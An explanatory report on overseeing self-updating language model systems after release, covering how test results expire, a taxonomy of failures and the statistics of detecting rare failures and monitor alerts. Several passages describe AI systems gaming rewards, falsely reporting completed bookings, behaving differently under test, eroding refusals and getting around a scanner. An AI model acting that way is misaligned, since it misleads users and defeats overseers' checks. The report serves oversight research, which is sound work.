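# Human oversight of self-updating language model systems after release

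## What a self-updating language model system is

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on language models. A language model system is self-updating if its use after release changes how it behaves later. It may retrain on its users' reactions, keep notes about earlier tasks, write small programs for itself, or rearrange the steps it follows. Human oversight of such a system means that people keep examining what it does after the developer's tests end and public use begins, and that they have a way to get faults fixed. The need for this oversight depends first on how long the developer's test results remain accurate.

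### The frozen model and its tests

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's AI policy essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) divides the usual life of a model into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. To freeze a model, the developer stops training and saves the weights as a checkpoint, a fixed version of the model. Testers at the company or at a government institute examine the checkpoint, and the company then releases that same checkpoint. Transformer's news explainer *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling the released model it did a good job does not change its weights. If the developer later gathers feedback and trains a better version, the four steps start again.

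A test result holds for as long as the thing tested and the thing in use are the same. A finding that a model refuses to write malware is as good six months after release as it was on the day of the test, provided that nobody has replaced the model. (It may have been a poor test. Freezing does nothing about that.)

Between release and retirement, a model file accumulates benchmark reports, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of stored numbers. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on models that train after release, identifies the loss of this certification as the main drawback of such training, ahead of computing time. The paper proposes a model that learns while the shipped file stays the same. That might keep the records matched to the file, but a model that has learned something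 behaves differently, even if its file is unchanged.

### Four things that can change

The most useful description of self-updating comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Their subject is agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over several steps. They describe an agent by four components that can change:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

Here M is the language model with its weights, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools and W is the workflow. As the agent works on a task it leaves a record, τ, which lists the situations it met and the actions it took. It then receives feedback, r. The feedback may come from outside, such as a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function f turns all this into new components:

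θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The system after a task depends on the system before it, what happened during the task, and how the result scored. The function may change one or more of the system's four components.

Updating the weights is ordinary training, except that the data comes from the system's own activity. A coding assistant might update its weights to make more of the kinds of suggestions that its users accept. Some research systems also set their own exercises. One that Shao and colleagues studied alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them.

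A system that updates itself through memory stores information about past tasks and reads it back when a similar task comes up, without changing its weights. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody has asked for because its records link refunds with good ratings.

Tools are programs that the model can run. An agent can write a new tool and keep it, or download one. For example, an office assistant that has to convert a batch of files might find a free converter on a public code site and add it to its collection. If the converter contains hidden code that leaks data, the assistant adds that code too.

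The workflow is the order of the steps and how the work is divided among them. For example, a system that writes reports might score better when it writes three drafts of each report and picks one, and so make that its standard procedure.

The rule applies again after every task, so θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). Each update starts from the result of the last, so a system's state after a thousand tasks can depend on all of them. Two copies of the same release that have served different customers may have become different systems, and an evaluator who tests one may learn little about the other.

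Shao and colleagues describe the designer as seeking the update function f that maximises total utility over all tasks, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ), where u typically measures performance. Caution about harmful requests counts toward that sum only if someone builds it into the feedback, and the rule does not otherwise protect it. Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for updates that lead to unintended harm, and their experiments found cases in all four components. Drift is a broader term for any change nobody decided on that moves a system's behaviour away from what the testers saw.

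### What companies sell at the end of 2026

Language model systems commonly update themselves through stored memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a research preview of dreaming, which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled review of an agent's past sessions. Dreaming looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences and rewrites the stored memory between sessions. The customer decides whether the rewritten memory takes effect automatically or only after a person reviews it.

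Products that change their own tools and workflow are newer. Noeri, a startup that launched in November 2026 with $110 million in funding, studies how a company works and then proposes different instructions, or a different tool or model, for a given step. Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, reports that each proposal comes with an explanation and that a person reviews it before it takes effect. The company's own site, in *The plural of intelligence*, instead emphasizes learning and advertises agents that learn from every task, failure and correction.

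*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes weight changes as still under research and memory as in wide use. There is at least one commercial exception. The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

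### Which changes count

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as "continual learning", the usual term in the field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Transformer both reserve the term for changes to the weights. Transformer compares a chatbot with memory to a man who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes. Shao and colleagues count all four components as self-evolution. Pacchiardi and colleagues include memory, weights, and in-context learning, in which a model adjusts to what it has read so far in the current conversation.

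The Oxford essay uses the narrow definition because weights are harder to repair than stored documents. If a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it. But nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights while leaving everything else intact, a task the essay compares to brain surgery.

This contrast has exceptions. A developer who has kept earlier checkpoints can go back to one, which is called a rollback, but this removes everything the model has learned since, along with the harmful pattern. Deleting a document is a full repair only when the fault is confined to that document. One of the coding agents that Shao and colleagues examined condenses its past runs into general strategies, and Anthropic's dreaming draws lessons from many sessions together, so a bad lesson could survive in several rewritten notes after the original record is gone. Deleting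 a faulty tool is simple, but it does not undo a data leak the tool has already caused. Restoring an old workflow is also simple if somebody saved it.

This report uses "self-updating" in the wider sense, to cover changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow. It excludes adjustment within a single conversation, which disappears when the conversation ends unless the system stores something from it. A change to any of these components affects users, but the operator who has to undo it needs to know which one changed, because each requires a different repair.

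### Do test results expire?

An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to make its case. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has only limited ability to help exploit known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The essay then describes what six months of these updates might do.

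Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes more knowledgeable about exploiting them. When it refuses a request, other users object that they are professionals testing their own systems, which is usually true. CodeBot learns that giving way after an objection tends to please people, so it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. It may also learn to recognise tests by signs such as formal wording or systematic probing, and behave more carefully in them than in everyday use. In each case, the evaluators' report no longer describes the current model. Constant testing is not an easy solution, because a system that learns from its interactions also learns from the tests, and may only get better at passing them.

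The essay is a thought experiment and contains no measurements. According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn new things, and what a model learns about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else. The story about refusals requires little more than a system that learns from user satisfaction. The story about tests is the weakest of them as an argument against updating in particular, since a frozen model could have learned to recognise tests during its original training. An updating model, however, can also develop this habit after testing has ended.

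Others have raised the same concern independently of CodeBot. An article in Lawfare questions how useful an audit before release is if work in a pharmaceutical laboratory gradually adds to a model's dangerous abilities, or if a user permanently weakens its safeguards. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning. Ten months later she launched Noeri, which she co-founded.

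The contrary view is that tests can still be useful for a system that changes through use, as long as each change arrives as a separate version and someone tests that version first. The Oxford essay accepts this for ordinary updates. Cursor also works this way. Jackson and colleagues run a set of tests on each new checkpoint and release it only if the results are good. On this view, Cursor still follows the old cycle but completes it faster.

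That answer is fair, but it holds only if the new test is as good as the old one. Jackson and colleagues describe checking for significant regressions with test suites that include the company's own CursorBench. The Oxford essay describes experts testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon by probing it with increasingly sophisticated requests. Such an evaluation is hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. The answer also covers only changes that wait for a new version. Noeri's proposals wait because a person sees each one first, but a memory that rewrites itself overnight does not, unless the customer has chosen to review it.

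### Oversight and control

Approving an update before it takes effect is a different job from reviewing last week's activity for signs of trouble, but laws and standards often call both "human oversight". Manheim and Homewood (2025) separate the two in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, objecting that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether anyone is really supervising a system.

Control, in their scheme, acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Examples include a hard limit on what an agent may do and a requirement that a person approve each action. Oversight either takes place after the fact or belongs to management and policy. It aims to detect failures, repair the damage or give people reasons to prevent the next failure. It includes reviews of logs, appeals against automated decisions and reports of near misses. Oversight can also help to prevent harm, but only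 if control is also available. For example, an automatic alarm that alerts a person to odd behaviour can help to prevent harm only if that person can stop the system.

Where the system ends depends partly on how it is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can regard the inspector as overseeing the line from outside, or as one of the controls within a larger system that includes both. They ask only that the organisation state which it means and explain how the oversight is supposed to work. They are also wary of human approval that is only a formality, where the system is not built to act on the person's judgement.

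Self-updating makes both control and oversight harder. Control depends on limits set in advance, or on a person who can judge quickly enough what to allow, and a system that acquires new tools may go beyond the limits its designers had in mind. Oversight depends on reviewers who understand the system, and that understanding becomes outdated as the system changes. Manheim and Homewood warn that changes in use can make a method of supervision fail without anyone noticing. Their example is a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel, but which later carries only children.

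Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision when nothing better is available. If reviewers look at half of a system's activity, recognise half of the faults in what they see, and repair half of those, they have dealt with one fault in eight. Manheim and Homewood regard detection, the ability to recognise a failure at all, as the one thing that every form of oversight needs.

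## The failures that monitoring is meant to catch

In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked people who already monitor AI systems what failures look like. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

### What practitioners report

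CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 invited experts from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 attendees. (These figures add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues also give a total of over 250.) Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the published quotations are only near-verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. CAISI also sorted excerpts from 87 papers, none later than June 2025. It started with a few papers that its own experts recommended and followed their references.

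The staff drafted a set of monitoring categories, compared it with sets that three language models proposed, and revised it after hearing from attendees. Six categories remained:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- human factors: are the outputs good, and is the system transparent to the people using it?
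- security: can anyone attack or misuse it?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws, standards and policies?
- large-scale impacts: does it promote "human flourishing"?

Several of the gaps that attendees described are worse for a system that changes. They found drift hard to detect. To notice it, an operator needs a baseline record of how the system behaved at the start and a threshold for how much deviation should trigger a review. Attendees questioned whether such baselines existed. They also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, since in live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Self-updating adds another difficulty because customers want some of the changes. An operator who finds that a coding assistant writes different code than it did in March still needs a way to tell whether the new code is better.

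Attendees also thought that the field neglects feedback loops between people and AI systems. They mostly discussed feedback as something useful that companies should collect more of, and one asked how teams use the latest customer feedback in further training. A self-updating system can also learn the wrong things from feedback.

Some attendees asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues found no consensus on what should trigger a new evaluation. Organisations already struggled to check new features from their vendors before switching them on, and an agent that writes its own tools adds features without any vendor release. Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour as hard to detect, since a system may act differently when it recognises that it is being monitored.

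Attendees warned of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easiest to get. Rao and colleagues add, from research on incident reporting, that a harm may be spread so thinly over thousands of people that it can't be seen in any individual case.

A survey like this is good evidence of what practitioners lack. If people from agencies, companies and universities all say that they have no agreed standards for monitoring, they probably have none. But nobody measured how often systems fail or which methods catch the failures, so the survey is poor evidence of either. The number of comments on a topic also partly reflects who came. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and Rao and colleagues cautiously suggest that this area may be underexplored. Attendees could also only describe failures that somebody had noticed. The evidence stops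 in mid-2025, before Anthropic introduced dreaming and before Noeri launched, so it is of little use for judging self-updating products in particular.

### Four senses of "rare"

A common argument for monitoring after release is that it catches rare failures. But "rare" can mean at least four things, and a method that works for one may be useless for another.

Some failures are rare. Suppose a health assistant confuses two drugs with similar names once in 50,000 conversations, with no pattern in who is asking or when. A reviewer who reads 500 conversations a week would take almost two years, on average, to see one case. The only way to find such failures sooner is to check more conversations, which in practice means using an automated monitor to read all of them and flag suspicious ones for review.

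Other failures affect few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated ratings and found that a model could learn to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who rewarded it for that, while treating everyone else properly. If every user has one conversation, a random sample of 1,000 is large enough to include about 20 with such users. But a reviewer who finds 20 bad conversations may put them down to occasional error, when one group of users is getting bad advice nearly every time. To see this, the reviewer has to sort the conversations by user or type of user.

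A failure can also start with a rare event and then become common. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then received a high rating for one unreasonable refund and began offering refunds that customers hadn't requested. A quarterly audit would eventually find the problem, but by then the company might have paid out three months of refunds. Logging every change to the agent's memory and running a test after each one would help more.

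Finally, a failure may be frequent but seem rare because nobody notices it. Williams and colleagues also trained a booking assistant whose booking tool returned errors. The simulated users could not see the errors and disliked hearing about them, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. An assistant like this could make the false claim after every failed booking and receive no complaints, at least until customers tried to travel. Ten transcripts would be enough to expose the problem if they included the tool's error messages, but reviewers might miss it even in ten million transcripts without them.

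A failure can be rare in several of these senses at once. For example, a bad note may enter a system's memory at one moment and affect only the customer whose assistant stored it.

### A working list of failures

The NIST categories sort monitoring by what an organisation measures, so they are less useful to a reviewer who wants to know how a changing system goes wrong. Researchers have sorted those failures in several ways. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for self-updating personal assistants, sorts them into four types by the harm done: leaking private information, carrying rules or permissions into a setting where they don't belong, stating guesses as facts, and acting without proper authorisation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, instead traces how a piece of stored information changes its role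 until it does damage.

The ten categories below draw on these and other sources and group failures mainly by how they arise. They overlap, and they are a working list rather than an established classification.

*Loss of earlier safety behaviour* can follow from harmless experience. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, trace the loss to records of ordinary tasks, from which an agent learns how to get things done but not when to refuse. A reviewer who gave the same requests to the original release and the current system would see the current one carry out more of those it should refuse. The loss can build up slowly through retraining or appear early through memory, in which case a test of a fresh copy with an empty memory will miss it.

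In *reward hacking*, a system scores well on its feedback without doing what its designers wanted the feedback to encourage. A reviewer would see good ratings alongside bad results, or advice that follows past successes and ignores the case at hand. In Shao and colleagues' tests, for example, a medical agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. A system with memory may start taking such shortcuts after one well-rated episode, while a system that is retrained may take a few rounds. A short test can end before the shortcut has been rewarded, and a test that relies on the same ratings will count the shortcut as a success.

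*Harm confined to a small group of users* develops when a system uses cues about the people it talks to and learns which of them reward bad behaviour. Most transcripts look normal, and the bad ones form a pattern only when a reviewer groups them by user. Testers can miss the harm if none of their invented users resembles the vulnerable ones. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of retraining, but the retrained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

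*False or malicious feedback* can corrupt what a system learns. The person giving it may mean no harm. In an example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, a stored remark that coffee relieved someone's migraine may lead the agent to recommend coffee and neglect the general guidance. The corruption may also be deliberate. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could plant false claims in a model that everyone uses. The error takes effect as soon as the agent reads the memory or the developer retrains the model. A reviewer would see it only in conversations on the affected topic, which a general test of ability is unlikely to include.

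An agent can give itself *unsafe tools or settings* by reusing something outside the situation it was good for. In tests by Shao and colleagues, one agent made a tool for removing names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical data, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Testing the tool on its original job will find nothing wrong, and the harm may come long after the task in which the agent made it. The reviewer has to compare the current use of a tool or instruction with its original purpose, even when the tool works or the instruction looks sensible.

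*Bad habits can spread between agents* that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that coding agents that seldom cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, although their weights never changed. A reviewer would see the same kind of shortcut in more agents' work each round, but testing one agent alone would give no warning. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to an epidemic, in which a rare first case can lead to a large outbreak if agents copy it faster than they correct it.

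Some harm comes from a sequence of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around a scanner in this way. A reviewer who approves one action at a time may see nothing wrong, so OpenAI recommends also asking what outcome the whole sequence is leading to. Such a sequence can occur within one long task, without any self-updating, and a short test may stop before it is complete.

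*Capability growth beyond what was tested* is easy to mistake for good news, because a reviewer sees the system succeed at tasks it used to fail and users have no reason to complain. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that self-updating agents may acquire abilities outside their original design. The growth may be gradual, or sudden if the agent adds a powerful tool. If tests correctly showed that the system lacked a dangerous ability at release, the developer may have built no safeguard against it.

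*Behaviour that differs under test* can arise when a model guesses what an evaluation is measuring and acts on the guess. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although the usual worry is that models behave better in tests. A reviewer would see better or worse behaviour in test results than in production records. The gap may exist from the first day or develop as the system updates, and measuring it requires both sets of records.

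The last category is *kinds of failure that nobody has named*. Their mechanism and speed are unknown, and a reviewer may at first see only a transcript that seems odd. Short tests miss them because testers write tests for failures they have already thought of.

### Why no list can be complete

A monitor, whether a person with a checklist or a language model with instructions, needs a description of what to look for. Nobody can write that description for a failure nobody has imagined. An item as broad as "harm to users" would cover everything but give the monitor little guidance. The booking assistant's false confirmation might well pass such a check, since the conversation shows a satisfied customer.

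People identify new kinds of failure by encountering them. When OpenAI staff saw the company's long-running model fail in ways that existing tests had not captured, the company paused access and built new tests from those incidents. The new tests can catch the same failures if they recur, but they don't reduce the number of other failures.

Self-updating probably increases that supply. Chen and colleagues argue that stored information can start out harmless and become unsafe when the agent keeps it too long, applies it too widely or gives it more authority than the original situation justified. The failure then comes from applying a stored item to a later task that it doesn't suit. An agent with 1,000 notes and 1,000 kinds of task has a million possible pairs of note and task, and more if notes combine, which is too many for anyone to review in advance.

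Reading an agent's notes is not enough to identify the dangerous ones. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that notes agents wrote during low-stakes coding chores led to unsafe actions in everyday tasks. Ratings of the notes' scope did not consistently predict how often this happened.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigns fixed tests to known risks and lists monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which people deliberately try to expose bad behaviour, as separate methods. Monitoring can find a failure that nobody has named only if someone spends part of their time reading real conversations without a category in mind, and is free to report a transcript as strange before they can say what is wrong with it.

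## What statistics says about finding rare failures

Suppose that a company runs a support assistant that handles a million conversations a day. Before release, its staff run 100,000 test conversations and see no failures. How many failures a day could customers still meet? (The assistant is imaginary and so are its failure rates, although OpenAI has measured how often some failures occur in its own traffic.)

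### The rule of three

Suppose each of n test conversations fails with probability p, independently of the others. Each then passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were high, a clean result would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

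(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. For an assistant that handles a million conversations a day, that is about 30 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests, equal to three days of the assistant's traffic. A single failure among the original 100,000 tests would raise the bound to about 47 a day.

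The same formula gives the chance of missing a particular fault. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would affect about ten conversations a day, and 100,000 tests would have a 37% chance of missing it.

The 95% is easy to misread. It means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would rarely pass every test. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To get a probability of that kind, an assessor needs Bayesian statistics, which starts from a belief held before the tests and revises it in light of the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for software in aircraft, railways and power plants. They show that an observer who starts out knowing nothing, and then sees the software run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance of a further failure-free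 period t at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If we count conversations instead of hours, the assistant has a 1 in 2 chance of completing its next 100,000 conversations without a failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of completing its first full day without one.

An observer who starts out more confident will get better odds, but mostly because of that initial confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe, before the test begins, that the software will last a million hours.

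### What an update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that p stays the same. Suppose the company retrains the assistant and releases a new version every five hours, which is as often as Cursor can release its coding model. Each version then serves about 208,000 conversations. A fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations would appear about twice per version on average, with a one-in-eight chance of not appearing at all. A fault that occurs in one in a million would have about a four-in-five chance of not appearing. Even if someone checked every conversation perfectly and found no failures, the bound for that version would still be about 14 failures per million conversations, and the company would only have that result when it was already replacing the version.

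How much this matters depends on whether faults survive updates. A fault that exists in only one version causes about two failures before it disappears. But the next version may have a different fault, so customers could keep encountering ten failures a day while no single fault appears more than a few times. If the same fault passes from version to version, reviewers have a better chance of recognising it, provided they keep one record of failures across all versions.

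Memory can further reduce the evidence about each copy of an assistant. If 100,000 customers each have an assistant with its own memory, a million clean conversations in a day include only about ten from each copy.

The company could rely on its update process's track record instead of testing each version so heavily. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for estimating the chance that such a process will succeed again. If it has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 good versions, or about three weeks of five-hourly releases, this is about 99%. At that rate, the company should still expect a bad version about every three weeks.

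Littlewood and Strigini suspect that even this is optimistic, and self-updating gives further reasons to think so. The formula treats the releases as independent trials, whereas each self-update builds on the previous one. It also applies only if the first 100 versions are known to be good, and 208,000 conversations are too few to rule out very rare faults.

### When an old version's record still counts

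Discarding all the evidence after every update seems wasteful, but IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, nearly requires it. According to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021), the standard accepts past experience only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict because small changes seldom make a system drastically less reliable.

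However, a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse the new fault may be. They cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault barely improves reliability, and a careless repair could add one that causes an error every week. They also report that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

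*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies how quickly a company can safely expand a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If an assessor is initially 82% sure that the vehicles have no safety faults, a period without accidents justifies 95% confidence that another period of the same length will also be accident-free. An assessor who is initially 92% sure can have the same confidence about a period about five times as long. For the support assistant, 82% initial confidence would raise the chance of another 100,000 clean conversations from one half to at least 95%.

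Nobody should be 82% sure that a language model has no faults. Bishop and colleagues do not generally expect such confidence in complex machine-learning systems either, and they offer a variant of the calculation for systems that probably have a very low failure rate rather than no faults. Both versions require the system and its use to stay the same. For vehicles that are upgraded often, the calculation holds only for the short periods between upgrades.

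They do think an assessor can count the old version's clean record as the new version's own if the developer shows convincingly that the upgrade did not reduce safety. Any error would then be in underestimating the new version's safety.

The difficulty is in showing it convincingly. Strigini (2025) gave an example in a workshop talk. Suppose that a safety argument puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

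0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. With the same numbers, the support assistant's expected failures rise from one every ten days to about 1,000 a day. Such doubts are realistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment before operation can be.

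Salako and colleagues account for the doubt by assigning a probability to the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. A clean record for the old version then reduces the testing that the new one needs, but if the record is extremely long, the required testing starts to rise again. This happens because the record makes the old version look almost perfect, while their cautious assumptions allow that the new one could be much worse.

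*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), the most recent work in this line, also finds only a modest benefit. Its example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

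After an update, an old record is therefore about as reliable as the separate reason for believing that the update did no harm. For example, if the support assistant stores a new note and the logs show that it reads the note only in conversations about invoices, its old record on other topics still applies. Retraining the weights can change the assistant's behaviour on any topic, so it gives no similar reason to rely on the old record. Tests on the new version can provide part of that reason, but only for the behaviours they cover.

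### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that each test passed. Asking a language model the same question many times can provide more information, because its answer can vary. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, but repeated sampling can reveal the risk.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test. It defines a query's elicitation probability, q, as the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The method has four steps.

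1. Measure q for each query in a test set, for example 1,000 queries.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. Among n queries, the most dangerous should score about ψₙ, where S(ψₙ) = 1/n. Solve ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b for ψₙ, then convert it back into a probability.

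The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight. They can measure how q grows between the top 1% and the top 0.1% on a test set of 1,000 queries, then extend the line to the top 0.001%, the worst query in 100,000.

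The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 queries with a language model, used some as the test set, and treated the rest as the deployment so they could check the forecasts. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

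Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio could still be a small absolute difference. An operator could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to look harder, but it would be a poor basis for promising that a failure won't happen.

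Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, 1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ). That chance can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. If each of the support assistant's million daily conversations had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure that day would be 63%.

The method assumes that future queries resemble past ones. The experiments varied the number of queries but drew them from the same source, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. In a self-updating system, q can also change with each update because it depends on the model as well as the query, so the company would have to measure it again each time. Measuring it on the same 1,000 queries every five hours could still be worthwhile, since a rise in the highest values would give the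 company a warning before any customer met the failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest q in real time during deployment.

Measuring q takes many answers, though, because a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only about once in every 10,000 answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword, but this misses other ways of saying the same thing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer from fewer samples.

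They first make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it complies more readily. They sample answers from the copy, which produces harmful ones much more often, and then correct for the difference. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate for a query c is

Q(c) = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / u(xᵢ | c)

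where k is the number of answers, h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model rates answer xᵢ as harmful and 0 otherwise, and p and u are the chances that the original and the unsafe copy would give that answer. This technique, importance sampling, matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also show how misleading a single answer per query can be. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they generated 10,000 answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. Rephrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised another small model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to almost one in five.

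That sensitivity is worrying for systems with memory, since a stored note also changes the text the model reads. Angell and colleagues did not test this. They worked with single questions and relatively small models that do not reason at length before answering. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model from another developer may not have. It also depends on a judge model that can make mistakes.

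### How many alerts are real

Once the support assistant is in use, the company can have a monitor read every conversation. Suppose that the monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal conversations. Failures occur at 1 in 100,000, so a day's million conversations contain ten. The monitor flags about ten real failures and 1,000 normal conversations. Its alert precision, the share of alerts that are real, is

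9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Normal conversations outnumber failures by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false alerts than there are alerts for real failures. The monitor is still very useful, because a reviewer has to read about 100 alerts to find one failure, compared with an average of 100,000 conversations when picking them at random.

At five minutes per alert, reading 1,010 alerts a day takes 84 hours, the work of 12 people who each read for seven hours. Each reviewer would see less than one real failure a day on average, and reviewers miss some of the failures they are shown. With a new version every five hours, each version produces about 210 alerts, of which two are real. The company would need three or four people reading at all times to finish one version's alerts before the next version arrives.

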